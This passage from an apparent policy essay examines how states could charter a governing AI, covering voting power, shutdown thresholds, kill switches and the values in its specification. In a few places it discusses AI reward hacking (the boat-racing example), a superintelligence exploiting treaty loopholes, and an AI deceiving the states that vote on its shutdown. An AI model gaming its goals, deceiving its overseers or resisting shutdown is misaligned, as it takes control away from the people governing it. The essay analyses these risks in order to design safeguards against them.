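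These repairs would not close every gap. In 2016 OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game, rewarding it for points and expecting it to finish the race. Instead, it drove in circles hitting the same targets and outscored human players. A superintelligence could search for similar gaps throughout a treaty, which would contain far more than one simple rule.

The usual legal answer is to interpret a text in light of its purpose. That would defeat the 30-day trick, but the judges in 1949 used the same method to find a power that the UN Charter did not mention. A charter could instead require a strict reading of the AI's powers and a broad reading of the limits on them, so that doubtful cases would be decided against the AI. Some of those cases would involve real threats, which the AI would have to leave to governments.

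### What a narrow mandate can deliver

Nearly every limit in this design makes a charter easier for states to accept but leaves the AI less able to provide the security they wanted from it. Chesterman (2025) suggests that the Security Council's deeper problem may be a mismatch between what people expect of it and what its members are prepared to deliver. A charter could have the same problem from the start if governments promised their citizens protection from superintelligence but gave the AI only the power to inspect declared sites.

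How serious this is depends on what the states fear. If the United States and China mainly fear each other's largest datacentres, a narrow mandate could relieve much of that fear, because training a frontier model still takes hardware that is hard to hide. Guarding against a small team with a better algorithm would require the AI to watch researchers as well as chips, and few governments would agree to that. The large datacentres are probably the more urgent worry at present, so a narrow mandate would be worth having. But if algorithms kept improving at their past rate, a small team could become the greater worry well before a ten-year mandate expired. States would then have to widen the mandate or accept less protection from it, and the AI might be their best-informed adviser on that choice.

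## Setting the voting rules

Many of the limits on a governing AI's mandate take effect only if somebody votes. A board has to approve a long order, for instance, and the parties have to renew the mandate when it expires. The charter must therefore specify who votes, how many votes each government has, and how many votes a decision needs. Five decisions matter most:

- choosing the values in the AI's model specification
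- switching the system on
- approving its most serious acts, such as closing a datacentre for good
- amending the charter
- shutting the system down

Some mistakes are much harder to undo than others, which is a reason not to use one voting rule for all five decisions, though a single rule would be simple. Switching on a misaligned superintelligence might be irreversible, whereas a state can replace the chips it lost to a bad order.

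### Counting states, people or money

If every UN member had one vote, the United States would have about 0.5 percent of the total. It would have about 4.2 percent if votes were allocated by population and 26 percent if they were allocated by economic output, based on figures in Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Allocating votes by computing power would give it an even larger share, since the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance that Pilz and colleagues counted in 2025.

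Each of these rules would seem unfair to somebody. If each state had one vote, countries with less than a tenth of the world's people could form a majority. If votes were weighted by population, India and China would have about 35 percent between them and could block anything that needed a two-thirds majority. If votes were weighted by money, poor countries would have almost no say over a system that governed them.

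Drafters can adjust any of these rules with a supermajority, which raises the share of votes a decision needs, or with a veto, which lets one member block a decision. A high enough supermajority in effect gives a veto to any member with a large share of the votes. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF), a country's votes depend mostly on its financial contribution, and the United States has about 16.5 percent of the total. The most important decisions need 85 percent, so none can pass without US support. In 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to shift votes towards emerging economies, but the change didn't take effect until January 2016, mainly because the US Congress took five years to approve it.

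A double majority counts votes in two ways. Most laws in the Council of the European Union need the support of 55 percent of member states, and those states must represent 65 percent of the population. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) treats the system as a combination of three weighted votes, because the EU also requires at least four states to block a law. Without that condition, Germany, France and Italy could block any law by themselves. A charter that required a double majority of states and people would protect both small and populous countries. It would do little for the United States, which would have only one vote as a state and has a small share of the world's population, so the United States would probably demand a veto as well.

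### Measuring voting power

A state's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. Suppose three states have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a decision needs 51. The state with 49 votes has no more influence than the state with one, because each can win only with the largest state's help.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published a measure of voting power in 1954. In it, voters join a coalition one at a time, and the voter who turns it from losing to winning is pivotal. A voter's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which that voter is pivotal. Three states can join in six orders. The state with 50 votes is pivotal in four of them and each of the others in one, so their indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

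For the Security Council, the calculation treats an abstention as a vote against, and goes as follows:

1. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, including all five permanent members.
2. An elected member is therefore pivotal only if it joins ninth, after the five permanent members and exactly three elected ones.
3. There are 84 ways to choose those three from the other nine elected members. The eight members who join earlier can do so in 8! orders (8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1), and the six who join later in 6! orders.
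4. All fifteen members can join in 15! orders, so each elected member's power is

(84 × 8! × 6!) / 15! = 4/2145, or about 0.19 percent

5. The ten elected members together have 40/2145. This leaves 2105/2145 for the permanent five, or 421/2145 each, which is about 19.6 percent.

The Security Council's permanent members hold a third of the seats but about 98 percent of the voting power, as *Induced Representations in Cooperative Games with Homogeneous Groups of Players* (2026) finds.

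*Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) compares three indices of voting power, which differ widely on how much more power a permanent member of the UN Security Council has than an elected one. On the Shapley–Shubik index, a permanent member has about 100 times as much. On the Banzhaf index, which counts the winning coalitions that would fail without a given member, the ratio is about 10. The Deegan–Packel index counts only winning coalitions with no member to spare. Each of these contains all five permanent members and four of the ten elected ones, so the ratio is only 2.5. Abe observes that critics of a voting rule have an incentive to quote the index that makes power look most concentrated, while supporters have an incentive to quote the one that makes it look least concentrated. Negotiators would benefit from agreeing on an index before they compare drafts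 of a charter.

The Shapley–Shubik index also assumes that any voter might form a coalition with any other. *Weighted simple games and the topology of simplicial complexes* (2022) calculated power in Bosnia's House of Representatives after ruling out coalitions between parties that would not work together, which changed the results considerably. This may matter less for the Security Council. When Hosli, Moody and colleagues accounted for the United States, Britain and France tending to vote together, and Russia and China doing the same, in *Squaring the Circle?* (2011), the chance of a resolution passing hardly changed, partly because the two blocs offset each other.

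None of these figures includes private bargaining. In 2004 France drafted a resolution on children in armed conflict that would have led to monitoring in Chechnya and Northern Ireland. Russia and Britain objected behind closed doors, and "armed conflicts" was changed to "situations of concern" before the Council adopted the text unanimously. Hosli and colleagues also cite research showing that American aid to a country rises by 59 percent on average when the country joins the Council as an elected member. A governing AI could offer a small state far more than aid, so its charter should forbid it from offering benefits to the governments that vote on its powers.

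### How Intelsat shared its votes

The satellite organisation Intelsat shows how a leading power can share votes over a technology it dominates. Its 1964 interim agreement based votes on each member's expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American figure because of calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes. Its share would shrink as other countries joined, but a cap on the newcomers' votes kept it from falling below 50.5 percent.

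Fourteen important kinds of decision, however, required another 12.5 percent of the vote on top of the American share, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent after sixty days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 percent, so if all three sided with the United States, the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. Forethought notes that in practice members made most decisions unanimously.

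The United States had kept the negotiations out of the UN partly because it expected developing countries to want one vote each. The permanent agreements created an assembly in which each country had one vote. They also created a board in which votes were based on shares, and cut the American vote there to at most 40 percent.

Intelsat then lost its own dominance as it faced competition from domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional systems in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. It became a private company in 2001. A country that disliked its share of the votes could eventually use another network. Member countries would have no such alternative to a governing AI with a mandate to prevent rival superintelligences, so their votes would matter much more.

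### Intelsat for AGI

"Intelsat for AGI", a joint AGI project that William MacAskill proposes for Forethought, adapts these voting rules. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later by buying equity and accepting the rules. Taiwan could also join later, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group because he thinks its exclusion would make Chinese membership more likely.

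| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All states in good standing | 10%, half of it split equally and half by population | Unclear |
| Later members and investors | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only |

Votes follow equity. A simple majority settles ordinary questions. Major decisions, such as limits on the model specification, need two-thirds of the votes.

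The United States would decide every ordinary vote alone, so its Shapley–Shubik index of voting power would be 100 percent. A country that bought the whole 23 percent would gain a share of the profits but no voting power.

The outcome of major decisions depends on who buys the shares. If all the equity votes, the United States, with 52 percent, is 14.67 points short of two-thirds. The other founders have 15 points, so the nine founders can narrowly pass a decision if they all agree. Everyone else has 33 percent, a third of a point too little to block it. The United States can block any major decision by itself. If many small holders owned the other 48 percent and voters joined a coalition in random order, the United States would be pivotal whenever at least 14.67 points joined before it, which gives it 33.33/48, or about 69 percent, of the voting power.

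Companies can also buy equity, but their shares carry no votes. If they bought the whole 23 percent, only 77 points would vote. The United States' 52 points would then be 67.5 percent of the vote, enough to pass major decisions alone. Its share would reach exactly two-thirds when companies owned 22 percent. Selling shares to companies could therefore give one government control over the AI's values without amending the treaty.

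The 10 percent of equity reserved for states in good standing makes the problem worse. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, but states could be in good standing without being members. The plan also limits board seats to countries with more than 1 percent of the investment. If every UN member shared the reserved equity, even India would get only about 0.9 percent, and it would have invested nothing. If none of this equity carried votes, the United States could pass major decisions alone once companies owned 12 percent.

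The main text of the proposal also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision, so the United States would need the support of five of the other eight, whatever stake companies bought. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition. That may be an oversight in what Forethought presents as work in progress, but it matters because governments would sign the treaty, not the main text. Another solution is Intelsat's old formula, which required American votes plus a set share from other members. The United States would then need allied support however large its own share became.

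### Shareholders instead of states

Bostrom has outlined an alternative to state voting called open global investment. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments around the world could buy shares in them. Each company's home country would regulate it and promise not to seize it. Bostrom says he doesn't hold the idea with great conviction, but wants it worked out so people can compare it with other options.

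In one example, there are three classes of shares, with one, ten and a thousand votes per share. Anyone could buy one-vote shares. Only citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI could buy the others, and key parties might receive the thousand-vote shares as founders. Each country's holdings might be limited to about 20 percent.

Bostrom argues mainly that property and company law already work, while a new treaty body would be untested and slow to set up. Influential people in many countries would own shares, which would give them a personal reason to oppose confiscation. He also thinks the model is fairer than a project owned by one nation. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, and at 0.96 for a project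 owned equally by all Americans and nobody else.

A national project excludes about 96 percent of humanity, so it is fairly easy to design something more inclusive. Bostrom accepts that a UN project could be more inclusive than the company he proposes, but doubts that those who now hold power would support one. His share classes could undo much of the wide ownership he wants. If shares with a thousand votes each made up 1 percent of the total and one-vote shares made up the rest, the holders of that 1 percent would have about 91 percent of the votes. The host government would have great power without owning any shares, because it could forbid the company to release a product or develop a better model.

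Open global investment would also settle only who controls the developer. Shareholders can't authorise an AI to give orders to governments, so a governing AI would still need a charter between states. If the company kept the right to retrain the system, shareholders could vote to change the values that governments had agreed on. Bostrom intends open global investment for the period before full superintelligence, and expects that governance may need fundamental changes after that.

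### Large councils, small councils and chips

A charter could also leave most decisions to a small council, such as the fifteen-seat council in MIRI's earlier draft treaty or the US–China council proposed by Scher and colleagues. The table compares these councils with two other bodies. Its last column gives the share of all possible combinations of yes and no votes that would pass a proposal. Hosli and colleagues calculate this share for the Security Council.

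| Body | American voting power | Combinations that pass |
|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | 19.6% | 2.6% |
| Fifteen-seat council, simple majority | 6.7% | 50% |
| Two-state council | 50% | 25% |
| Intelsat for AGI, ordinary decisions | 100% | 50% |

The last column shows only how demanding each rule is, since real votes are not coin tosses. The fifteen-seat council can act easily, but the United States and China have just two of the eight votes they would need for a majority. In the two-state council they have the only votes, though other countries may join its discussions if both invite them. The draft allows this council to grow, and under its consensus rule every new member would get a veto. Adding Britain, France and Russia would cut the share of vote combinations that pass from 25 percent to 3.1 percent, almost as low as in the Security Council.

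States can ignore a vote they have lost, as Russia did in 2022. *Part III* of a report on AI chips with built-in controls (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a way to make that harder. Each chip would contain a processor that accepted new rules only if enough governments had signed them cryptographically. The chip's designers could require signatures from all *n* approving governments or from any *k* of them.

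Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, a state can block a change alone only if it has more than *n* − *k* votes. (Aarne and Petrie say "at least" *n* − *k*, which is one vote too few.) If a change needs 67 of 100 votes, a state needs 34 to block it, because if it had 33, the others would still have 67. The United States can veto IMF decisions that need 85 percent of the votes because it has 16.5 percent, which is more than *n* − *k*, or 15 percent.

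Aarne and Petrie expect every major state to insist on enough votes to block decisions, because a majority could otherwise slow down the chips that one country relies on. They also see a case for letting a supermajority overrule a single state, as a check on concentrated power. States might accept this if none of them knew which one the others would want to overrule. But if every state had to approve each decision, the least cautious government could block stricter safety rules, and so would decide how safe the system had to be.

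### Starting and stopping

If starting and stopping a governing AI require the same vote, any rule that makes the system hard to switch on makes it just as hard to shut down. The reverse veto is one example of this problem. Only 2.6 percent of voting combinations in the Security Council would pass a resolution to end an open-ended mandate, the same share that would pass one to create it. Under an 85 percent rule, states with 16 percent of the votes could keep a dangerous system running.

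The draft by Scher and colleagues requires both American and Chinese approval to start a monitored training run, but it allows the technical body to order a pause on its own if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour. Each council member's veto over that body weakens this power, since China could apparently veto a pause in a Chinese run.

A charter could set a lower threshold for stopping than for starting. Suppose that nine states vote on whether to shut the system down. If it is dangerous, each has a 60 percent chance of recognising this and voting to stop it. If it is sound, each has a 10 percent chance of voting to stop it anyway, by mistake or for its own advantage. With these invented figures, and with each state deciding independently, the chance of a shutdown is:

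| Votes needed to stop | Dangerous system | Sound system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 61% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 5.3% |
| 6 | 48% | 0.006% |
| 9 | 1% | Practically zero |

With nine states voting, a two-thirds rule would require six votes to shut the system down, and would leave a dangerous system running more than half the time. Letting any one state stop it would catch nearly every danger, but would also shut down a sound system in most votes. Requiring three votes works well here. In practice, though, the states would not judge independently, since they might all rely on the same evidence, some of it from the AI. No threshold would help if the system deceived all nine states, but a threshold of three could still work if it deceived six, because the other three could vote to stop it.

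Intelsat for AGI appears to choose the most cautious row of the table, since the leaders of every founding state would have access to the kill switches, while unlocking the encrypted weights would take six of the nine founders. Bostrom suggests a middle course in which each of *M* countries would hold a key and regularly send a signed message. The datacentres would run only while at least *N* messages arrived. With nine countries and *N* set at four, it would take six countries staying silent to stop the system. If *N* were seven, three would be enough. Because silence counts as a vote to stop, the AI would not keep running by default if the council could not meet.

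A low threshold for stopping gives a minority bargaining power. In Aarne and Petrie's design, a chip's rules expire after, say, three months, and the chip locks unless they are renewed. A state that had secretly freed its own chips from the controls could refuse to renew and disable everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest requiring every approver to agree to new rules but letting a majority extend the old ones. If the threshold for an extension is too low, however, a government might agree to stricter rules in public and then secretly extend the old ones for its own datacentres.

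They also suggest that chips whose rules expire could fall back on a restrictive basic set instead of locking completely. A governing AI could have a similar fallback. If its mandate lapsed, it might keep publishing the register of datacentres but lose the power to give orders. A lapse would then cause less disruption, so threatening to cause one would give a blackmailer less leverage.

For a nine-member board, a reasonable arrangement might let any three states pause the AI for thirty days and require five to keep it off for longer. At least six would have to agree to switch it on, restart it after a long stop, or change its values. Amending the charter should take at least seven votes, because otherwise six states could abolish the right of the other three to call a pause.

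## Agreeing on the values the AI must follow

Someone has to write the first version of a governing AI's values, its model specification, before nine states can vote to change them. The AI would act on this specification, and the charter could never foresee every case. Suppose the AI finds an illegal training run in a datacentre that also monitors patients in several hospitals. It can shut the site down at once and endanger the patients, or wait a day and perhaps let the run finish. Its choice would depend on the relative weight the specification gives to a likely harm to a few people and an uncertain harm to everyone. If governments had left the specification to a few engineers, those engineers would have made that choice for every state under the charter.

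AI companies today decide for themselves what to write in the documents that set out their models' values. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes an evolving text of background values and explicit rules, with a process for changing individual parts. A company can work this way because a customer who dislikes the result can use another product, an option that a state under a governing AI would not have.

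A narrow mandate would require agreement on fewer values. An AI that only enforced limits on datacentres would not need values concerning marriage or religion. But it would still have to weigh security against privacy whenever it searched a site, and a government's wishes against the interests of its people.

### National rules on the values of AI

The two leading AI powers already regulate the values of AI, and their rules conflict. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require services offered to the public in mainland China to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". They prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity.

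A Chinese national standard in force since November 2025 gives companies a way to test whether a model follows required values. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) lists 31 risks, eight of them under the heading of socialist core values. Its recommended method uses a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 on each of those eight. At least 90 percent of a model's sampled output must be free of all 31 risks. A second bank tests whether the model refuses too much, and includes questions about China's political system and history that the model should answer. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed the registration that China requires before a public launch, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of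 political alignment*.

President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order itself names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a dogma to keep out. That December, the White House's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) directed agencies to write these principles into new contracts. The privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations have since asked the government to drop the requirement from its draft contract terms, calling the principles ill-defined.

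The American rule is much narrower, since it covers only what the government buys. But a governing AI would have to serve both governments with one specification. If someone asked it how many protesters the Chinese army killed in Beijing in 1989, a careful and accurate answer would meet the American standard and probably break the Chinese one.

### How far the models differ

Chinese and American models differ on politics. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese models and five others 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10 and 60 percent of the time, and the others at most 2.8 percent. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics,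 which suggests that regulation caused it rather than weak technology, though the study can't prove this.

Developers seem to introduce some of these differences in post-training, when they shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) asked seven small models, before and after post-training, which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a dispute. Six of the seven shifted towards their developer's country or region. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly neutral to favouring China by odds of about 18 to 1. However, the other three Chinese models ended close to neutral or slightly against China. With only seven models, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would also occur by chance about one time in eight.

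The models are much more alike on everyday morality. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models. They compared the models' answers to the first with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American people, and their answers to the second with those of 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people. All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, made only a small difference. *Cross-cultural value alignment frameworks for responsible AI governance* (2025) also reports that models from both regions tend to prefer truth to loyalty and the community to the individual.

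Engineers in Beijing and San Francisco could probably agree on much of a specification, but many Chinese people might not share the values in it. Chinese and American models also differ most on political authority and on which side is right in disputes between states, which are the questions a governing AI would face.

UN treaties normally have equally valid texts in the organisation's six official languages, but an AI that read the charter in Chinese might rule differently from one that read it in English. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in those six languages, and then had each model judge how favourable its own description was. The judgments varied with the developer's region and, even for the same model, with the language. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study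 on China’s media’*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Governments would therefore have to pick one authoritative language or test the system for consistency in all six.

### How states agreed on human rights

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is the best-known case of states agreeing on values. In 1946 the UN set up a Commission on Human Rights, chaired by Eleanor Roosevelt. John Humphrey, a Canadian lawyer on the UN staff, compiled a first draft from national constitutions and private proposals, and the French jurist René Cassin reworked it. In the autumn of 1948 a General Assembly committee that included every member state spent more than 80 meetings on the text.

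The delegates agreed on many rights, but not on where rights come from. Brazil wanted to mention that humans are made in the image of God. Peng Chun Chang, the Chinese delegate, replied that China had a large share of humanity and different traditions, which he had not asked the others to adopt. The delegates left God out and deleted a phrase that traced human reason and conscience to nature. Jacques Maritain, a French philosopher who took part in a parallel UNESCO inquiry, reported that its members agreed about the rights "on condition that no one asks us why".

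On 10 December 1948 the General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. The Soviet Union and five other communist states thought it neglected economic rights and the authority of the state. Saudi Arabia objected to the right to change one's religion, and South Africa was building apartheid, which conflicted with the Declaration.

The Declaration was not a binding treaty, and the agreement weakened when states tried to write one. In 1952 the Assembly decided to split the work into two covenants, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights. It adopted both in 1966, and they entered into force in 1976, 28 years after the Declaration. The United States has ratified only the first covenant and China only the second.

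UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* came about faster. UNESCO's members commissioned it in 2019. A group of 24 experts wrote a draft, and all 193 members adopted the final text in November 2021. The United States was not a member at the time; it rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of 2026. The Recommendation sets out four broad values, such as human dignity and a flourishing environment, and ten principles, such as fairness and human oversight. It also opposes the use of AI for mass surveillance. China, which has one of the world's largest surveillance systems, accepted this, presumably because the Recommendation is not binding. Members also agreed that they should generally not leave life-and-death decisions to AI. Giving a governing AI power over a hospital's datacentre would be hard to reconcile with that principle from the start.

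### What vagueness bought

Article 17 of the Universal Declaration gives everyone the right to own property "alone as well as in association with others", and forbids anyone to take it "arbitrarily". A capitalist could read this as protecting private companies, and a communist as protecting collective farms. The drafters of the covenants failed to settle when a state may seize property and what it must pay, and neither covenant contains a general right to property.

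Vague wording let governments adopt the Declaration within two years of starting work. It also let people apply the text more widely over time. Dissidents and independence movements later used the Declaration against governments that had voted for it, and many new constitutions borrowed from it. Courts in different countries could also read the same words differently without the system breaking down.

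A governing AI could not leave the meaning of "arbitrarily" open in this way. It would in effect settle the meaning when it chose whether to compensate a company for closing its datacentre, and if it refused to decide, the datacentre would keep running. It could sometimes let each country follow its own reading, as the European Court of Human Rights does on sensitive subjects such as obscenity. But a limit on training runs is useless if some countries apply it loosely.

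Forethought's draft treaty has the same weakness. Forethought defines "beneficial" AGI partly as AGI that helps to protect individual rights and helps people live longer and happier lives. The United States and China could both sign that definition while disagreeing about nearly every case. To remedy this, states could negotiate over cases as well as principles, and attach several thousand decided examples to the charter, like the Chinese test bank. They would then discover their disagreements before the system was running. This would make the charter much harder to conclude, but most of the disagreements would exist without the examples.

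### A short list of prohibitions

States could agree only on what the AI must never do. For example, they could forbid it to deceive its supervisors, help any person or government seize power, or resist a lawful shutdown. People with very different ideas of a good society can agree on such a list, and states already accept a few absolute prohibitions, such as those on slavery and torture.

Even a ban on the worst crimes has to define them, and governments bargain over the definitions. The General Assembly adopted the Genocide Convention unanimously the day before it adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Earlier drafts had protected political groups as well as national, ethnic, racial and religious ones. The Soviet Union and several other states objected, and the final text leaves political groups out.

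The larger problem is that such a list would settle few of the AI's decisions. Neither shutting down the hospitals' datacentre nor waiting a day would break any of the prohibitions above, so the AI would have to choose on other grounds. The list could include a rule against endangering patients, but then anyone who wanted to hide a training run would put it in a datacentre that hospitals depend on, so that the AI couldn't shut it down. A charter should certainly include prohibitions, because they would rule out some terrible outcomes, but the AI would get most of its values from somewhere else.

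### Overlapping consensus

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls described an overlapping consensus, in which people who disagree about religion and the meaning of life accept the same political principles for their own reasons. A Christian and an atheist might both support freedom of conscience, the Christian because faith must be voluntary and the atheist because nobody has authority over belief. Rawls contrasted this with a truce, which each side would break if it became strong enough. The DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel suggested in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that developers might look for principles for AI in this way, with human rights as one candidate.

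Some evidence suggests that such an overlap exists. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive requests. Their rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time with those of an AI that applied OpenAI's specification. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and lower on political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. But about a third of the participants lived in the United States, all of them had to read English, and the AI had learned from human preferences.

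*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers that reflected different values, such as religious and secular advice, and their choices differed widely within each country. The English answers of 21 leading AI models nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched the preferences of only 41 percent of people. A specification that looked like common ground to the developers of those models could therefore leave out the values of more than half of the people surveyed.

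*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) also found wide disagreement among people with similar outlooks. The researchers analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries on whether AI is good or bad for humanity, and sorted them into eleven groups by their other values. Between 49 and 62 percent of each group took a favourable view, and most of the variation was within the groups rather than between them. The question was too general to show what rules people would want an AI to follow, but the result suggests that one delegate per country, or even per worldview, would miss much of the disagreement.

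Rawls's consensus was among reasonable citizens of a democracy. When he extended his theory to some non-democratic societies in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he used a shorter list of human rights that left out the right to vote. A consensus among all governments would have to cover even less, and somebody would have to decide which views were too unreasonable to count.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

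In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would do this roughly as follows:

1. The AI models what people want now, including what they want to become.
2. It estimates how their wishes would change if they had better information, more time to think and more experience of living together.
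3. It looks for wishes on which people would then converge.
4. It acts only where agreement is strong and its prediction is reasonably certain. A minority can prevent action more easily than a majority can bring it about.

Coherent extrapolated volition is attractive for a charter because neither bloc has to accept the other's values. A Chinese official and an American one could each expect that, with enough thought, people would come to agree with them. Yudkowsky wanted to remove the motive for fighting over what the programmers put into the first AI, and a charter must do the same.

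No government could check the result. If the AI announced that wiser versions of Saudi citizens would abolish the monarchy, neither the Saudi king nor anyone else could tell whether the prediction was correct, mistaken or a lie. Ratifying the charter would mean agreeing to unknown values. People might also disagree more as they learned more, in which case the method would recommend nothing on the subjects that divide them. Yudkowsky later wrote that he did not intend the method for the first advanced AI. It might suit a system that people already had good reason to trust, but a charter has to work before people have that reason.

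### Leaving hard questions to later votes

Nobody has a complete answer to which values the AI should follow, so the charter could settle a few points and leave the rest to a procedure. Forethought prefers this approach and designed its plan for a joint AGI project to avoid locking in major decisions. It hopes that a coalition of democracies would engage in moral reflection, compromise and trade. People have changed their minds about slavery and women's rights, so a charter that permanently fixed the values of 2026 would probably look terrible in a century.

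The AI would have to act before governments could vote on every question of value. If it made 1,000 rulings a day and one in a hundred raised a question of value that the charter left open, it would face ten such questions a day, or 3,650 a year, far more than any council of governments could debate. The AI would follow some default in the meantime, so whoever wrote the default would have decided most of the cases. If changing the default took six votes out of nine, any four states that liked it could keep it.

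A sensible default would be for the AI to choose the option the council can most easily undo. This would work for many disputes about chips and permits, but not for the hospitals, where patients might die if the AI acted and someone might finish a rival superintelligence if it waited.

### Bargaining over values

Governments would probably end up bargaining, whatever philosophy they cited. The mathematician John Nash analysed such situations in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Each side has a fallback, which is what it gets if the talks fail. From a few assumptions, such as that neither side should be able to do better without hurting the other, Nash showed that the parties should choose the agreement with the largest product of gains over the fallbacks:

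(value to A − A's fallback) × (value to B − B's fallback)

Suppose two blocs can choose between three charters. One follows bloc A's values, one is a compromise, and one follows bloc B's values. The numbers are invented.

| Charter | Value to A and B | Product with fallbacks of 2 and 2 | Product with fallbacks of 4.5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's values | 8 and 3 | 6 × 1 = 6 | 3.5 × 2 = 7 |
| Compromise | 5 and 5 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
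| B's values | 3 and 8 | 1 × 6 = 6 | A refuses |

When the blocs are equally strong, the compromise wins. If A then gains a lead in chips, so that it would do fairly well without any agreement and B would do badly, A's values win, even though nobody has found a new argument for them. A smaller change than the one in the table would also be enough. If B's fallback stays at 2, A's charter overtakes the compromise as soon as A's fallback rises above 3.5.

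Nash's theory also allows the parties to draw lots. An even chance of either bloc's charter is worth 5.5 to each of them on average, more than the compromise. With the unequal fallbacks, the best lottery would give A's charter an 85 percent chance, so the stronger bloc would gain through better odds instead. Governments are unlikely to choose a permanent authority's charter by lot, but they could get a similar benefit by dividing up the subjects. If A cared most about free speech and B about economic security, each could give way on the subject it cared less about. This works only where the subjects are separate, but B might think free speech threatened its security.

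Bargaining over values rewards power and ignores everyone outside the two blocs. It also encourages each bloc to improve what it would get if the talks failed, by racing ahead or by damaging the other's prospects. Defenders of bargaining can reply that a bloc will sign a charter only if it prefers the charter to no agreement. In the last column of the table, B's charter is worth less to A than no agreement, and this would still be true if philosophers proved B's values correct. Any specification based on an overlapping consensus or extrapolated wishes would also have to be worth more to each bloc than no agreement.

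### Who speaks for people without a say

The table also treats each bloc as if it had one set of values, but governments would do the negotiating. According to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2025*, 72 percent of the world's population lived under autocracies in 2024. When South Africa abstained on the Universal Declaration, its government was speaking for a black majority that it did not allow to vote. Most of Africa and much of Asia were still colonies and had no delegates.

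Democratic governments can also fail to represent some of their people. In October 1947 the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People petitioned the UN about the treatment of black Americans, many of whom could not vote in the South. The Soviet Union wanted an investigation, mainly to embarrass the United States. Eleanor Roosevelt, who sat on the association's board, would not support the petition at the UN, and the Commission on Human Rights had already decided it had no power to act on complaints. So the petitioners depended on their own government or its rival, and neither represented them.

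Surveys could show what people value without relying on their governments, but only where people can answer freely. Haslett and colleagues note that the World Values Survey has no Chinese answers to some of its questions about security and political regimes. A world assembly chosen by lot would have a similar problem, because delegates who criticised an authoritarian government might be punished when they returned home. People who distrust their institutions might welcome a governing AI as a replacement. Flanders and Nungsari discuss this possibility but could not test it, because nobody had asked their respondents whether they wanted AI to replace an institution.

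Governments could at least protect people they do not represent. Forethought proposes promising countries in good standing that nobody will use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty or persecute people on their soil. These promises conflict when a government persecutes its own citizens, because stopping the persecution might violate the country's sovereignty. A more modest rule would forbid the governing AI from helping any government identify or punish its critics. Governments that do this accepted UNESCO's statement against mass surveillance because they could ignore it afterwards. They would scrutinize this rule much more closely because the AI might follow it.

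## Negotiating and ratifying before the technology arrives

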